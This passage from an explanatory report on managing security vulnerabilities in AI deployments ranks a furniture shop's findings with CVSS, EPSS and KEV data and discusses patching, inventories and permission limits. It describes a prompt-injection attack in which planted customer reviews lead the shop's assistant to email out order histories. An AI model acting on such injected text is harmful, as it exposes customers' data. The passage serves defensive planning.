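Other weaknesses are visible but cannot be patched. In the RAND study, Alhajjar and colleagues advise organisations to treat some AI vulnerabilities as structural risks and manage them through system design, operating limits and monitoring. They would start with training data, context windows (the text a model can use at one time) and retrieval systems. The furniture shop can follow only part of this advice, because the company that trained the model controls the training data. The shop does control which reviews and orders the assistant may retrieve.

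A security manager could object that advice of this kind is hard to rank or budget. Unlike an ordinary flaw, a structural risk has no fixed version to install and no deadline for installing it. RAND's summary also gives no costs for its recommendations and no estimates of how many attacks they would prevent. A manager with money for one project can't tell from the summary whether to buy monitoring or redesign the retrieval system.

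The shop can avoid part of the problem by budgeting for a restriction instead of for the weakness. Suppose the assistant sends 30 emails a day and an employee needs a minute to approve each one. Approval then takes about 180 hours a year. Limiting the assistant to the address in the customer's account might take a programmer one day. The shop can compare these amounts of work without knowing how many attacks each measure would prevent. The address limit takes less work and blocks the particular theft that worries the shop, but it would not stop the assistant from giving customers false answers.

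### Ranking one queue in two ways

Suppose the shop now runs the assistant on its own model server and uses n8n to connect it to the order system. The shop's security team has five findings. The scores and KEV listing for the n8n flaw are real, but the other details are invented.

| Finding | CVSS | Evidence of exploitation | Exposure | What an attacker could reach | Remedy | Place by CVSS | Revised place |
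|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flaw in the model server | 9.8 | EPSS 0.4%, not in KEV | Internal network only | The server and customers' questions | Update | 1 | 4 |
| Command injection in an MCP server | 9.0 | EPSS 0.2%, not in KEV | One isolated test machine | Test data | Delete the server | 2 | 5 |
| CVE-2025-68613 in n8n | 8.8 | In KEV, EPSS 63.8% after a month | Open to the internet | The order system and its passwords | Update | 3 | 2 |
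| Prompt injection through reviews | 6.5 | No CVE record, 3 successes in 20 tests | Anybody can post a review | Order histories, which the assistant can email | Restriction only | 4 | 3 |
| Malicious package in the assistant's software | None | Already running on a company computer | Strangers published the code | Access keys | Remove it and replace the keys | 5 | 1 |

The malicious package ranks last by CVSS only because nobody has given it a score. It moves to first because the attacker's code is already running inside the company. The attacker may also have copied the keys, so the team has to delete the package, replace the keys, and look for signs that the attacker has used them.

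The n8n flaw moves up one place because attackers are known to use it, and because the program is open to the internet and holds passwords for other systems. The team should install the update and then check for earlier intrusions, as CISA requires of agencies in its most serious cases.

Prompt injection also moves up one place, although the only evidence comes from the shop's own tests. A stranger can reach the assistant without an account on any of the shop's computers, and the assistant has permission to send what he wants. The team can't wait for a patch, so it limits the assistant's email function the same day.

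The model server drops from first to fourth. Exploiting its flaw would do great damage, but an attacker would first need access to the internal network, and the EPSS score does not indicate that attacks are about to surge. Updating it at the next scheduled maintenance is reasonable. The MCP server drops to last because it runs on an isolated machine with no customer data.

The items are ranked only by danger, so the team need not work through them strictly in order. Deleting the MCP server takes five minutes, so somebody may as well do it right away.

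The order also depends on details that can change quickly. If the shop opened the model server to a business partner, the server's flaw would move above the prompt injection. If the assistant lost its email function, the prompt injection would fall to the bottom. If the team had ranked the findings a week after the n8n flaw became public, the filter would have marked it as not urgent, because its EPSS score was 3.5% and CISA had not yet listed it. n8n's exposure and stored passwords would still have kept its flaw above the model server's.

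This ranking is a matter of judgement, and another team could reasonably swap second and third place. With 500 findings instead of five, the shop would need fixed rules. Otherwise, the order would depend on who did the ranking that day.

### How trends change plans

Of the methods in this section, ranking by evidence of exploitation has the best measured support. In FIRST's test, EPSS was far more efficient than CVSS at identifying the flaws that attackers try to exploit. The test measured only prediction, so it doesn't show how many break-ins a better ranking prevented. There is less evidence to support using the analysis for longer-term decisions.

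There is good evidence that security teams are falling behind, but it doesn't show how much hiring would help. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, summarises a yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Exploited vulnerabilities started 31% of breaches, more than any other cause, and the median time to install a patch grew by 11 days. In a separate article on the same study, Tenable (2026) reports that organisations fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38%.

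The number of new vulnerability records is a poor guide to how many people a company needs. Help Net Security reports that in June, FIRST's forecasters advised organisations to budget by the growth in the number of software products with flaws. They expected the work to roughly double for teams that maintain code and to stay steady for teams that patch live systems. The number of records soon exceeded their forecast, but the distinction between the two kinds of team still makes sense. According to Hackaday, Microsoft's November update fixed nearly 1,100 flaws, only one of which was reported as actively exploited. Microsoft's engineers had to repair each flaw, while a customer could install many of the repairs together.

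A team also has to plan for months with unusually many urgent flaws. If 300 records a month concern the shop's products and 0.64% of them are urgent, the team will have about two urgent flaws in an average month. If flaws arrived independently, it would have five or more in about one month out of 20. Real flaws arrive in batches, so such months will be more frequent. An agreement with an outside company for emergency help may suit the shop better than a permanent extra employee.

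Some staff time should go to testing updates, because installing every patch within hours may cause failures. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told analysts that recent outages at large companies were partly due to the unintended consequences of patches and configuration changes, according to International Business Times. He didn't say how large that part was, and his company profits from demand for security products.

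Most of the other measures require an inventory of AI components. CISA requires agencies to identify and tag every publicly exposed system, and to confirm their public internet addresses and domain names each quarter. For an AI system, the inventory should also include models, libraries, MCP servers, the material the model can retrieve and the permissions of each agent. When CISA adds another Langflow flaw to its catalogue, a company with such an inventory can find its copies of Langflow in minutes. The case for an inventory is based on expert advice and common sense, since neither CISA's directive nor RAND's summary reports how many attacks an inventory prevents.

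Systems should be tested after they change as well as at regular intervals. After a supplier changes a hosted model, last month's results may no longer apply. If the shop repeats its review attack 60 times after a change and every attempt fails, it can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 5%, provided the attempts are independent. Rising reports of a new attack are a reason to add it to the tests. RAND's recommendation to test repeatedly under varied conditions is expert advice, but Ma and colleagues' repair experiment produced many faulty patches, which gives some support for testing repairs.

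Purchasing rules are spreading faster than evidence that they help. The June directive does not apply directly to federal contractors, but agencies have to review their contracts with them, according to the law firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the US government's security programme for cloud services, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. A buyer of AI services could also ask for notice of every model change and for reports of flaws on the supplier's own servers, which would fill two of the gaps in public records. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get either.

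The strongest argument for limiting an agent's permissions is that an attacker can't use a function the agent doesn't have. It's unclear how many incidents a company would avoid overall, because an attacker may find another route, but the effect is more certain than that of a filter that stops most malicious text. The Langflow attacks also support limiting permissions, since the intruders were after credentials, and a workflow program that can use only one limited key gives them less to steal. When reports of attacks through a certain kind of tool increase, a company can remove the agent's access to such tools within a day and restore it later.

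Retiring a product is justified when attackers are exploiting its flaws and the manufacturer will not fix them. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, the refrigeration controller that was attacked in under two hours, and attackers now exploit two of them. According to Clubic, the manufacturer stopped issuing patches in March, and supermarkets should take the device off the open internet and plan to replace it. This is expert advice, and the attacks are unusually direct evidence of the danger. The decision will often be less clear for AI software, because a newer model may have the same structural weakness as the old one. Replacing an abandoned agent program removes its known programming errors, but the new program still has to keep untrusted text away from powerful tools.
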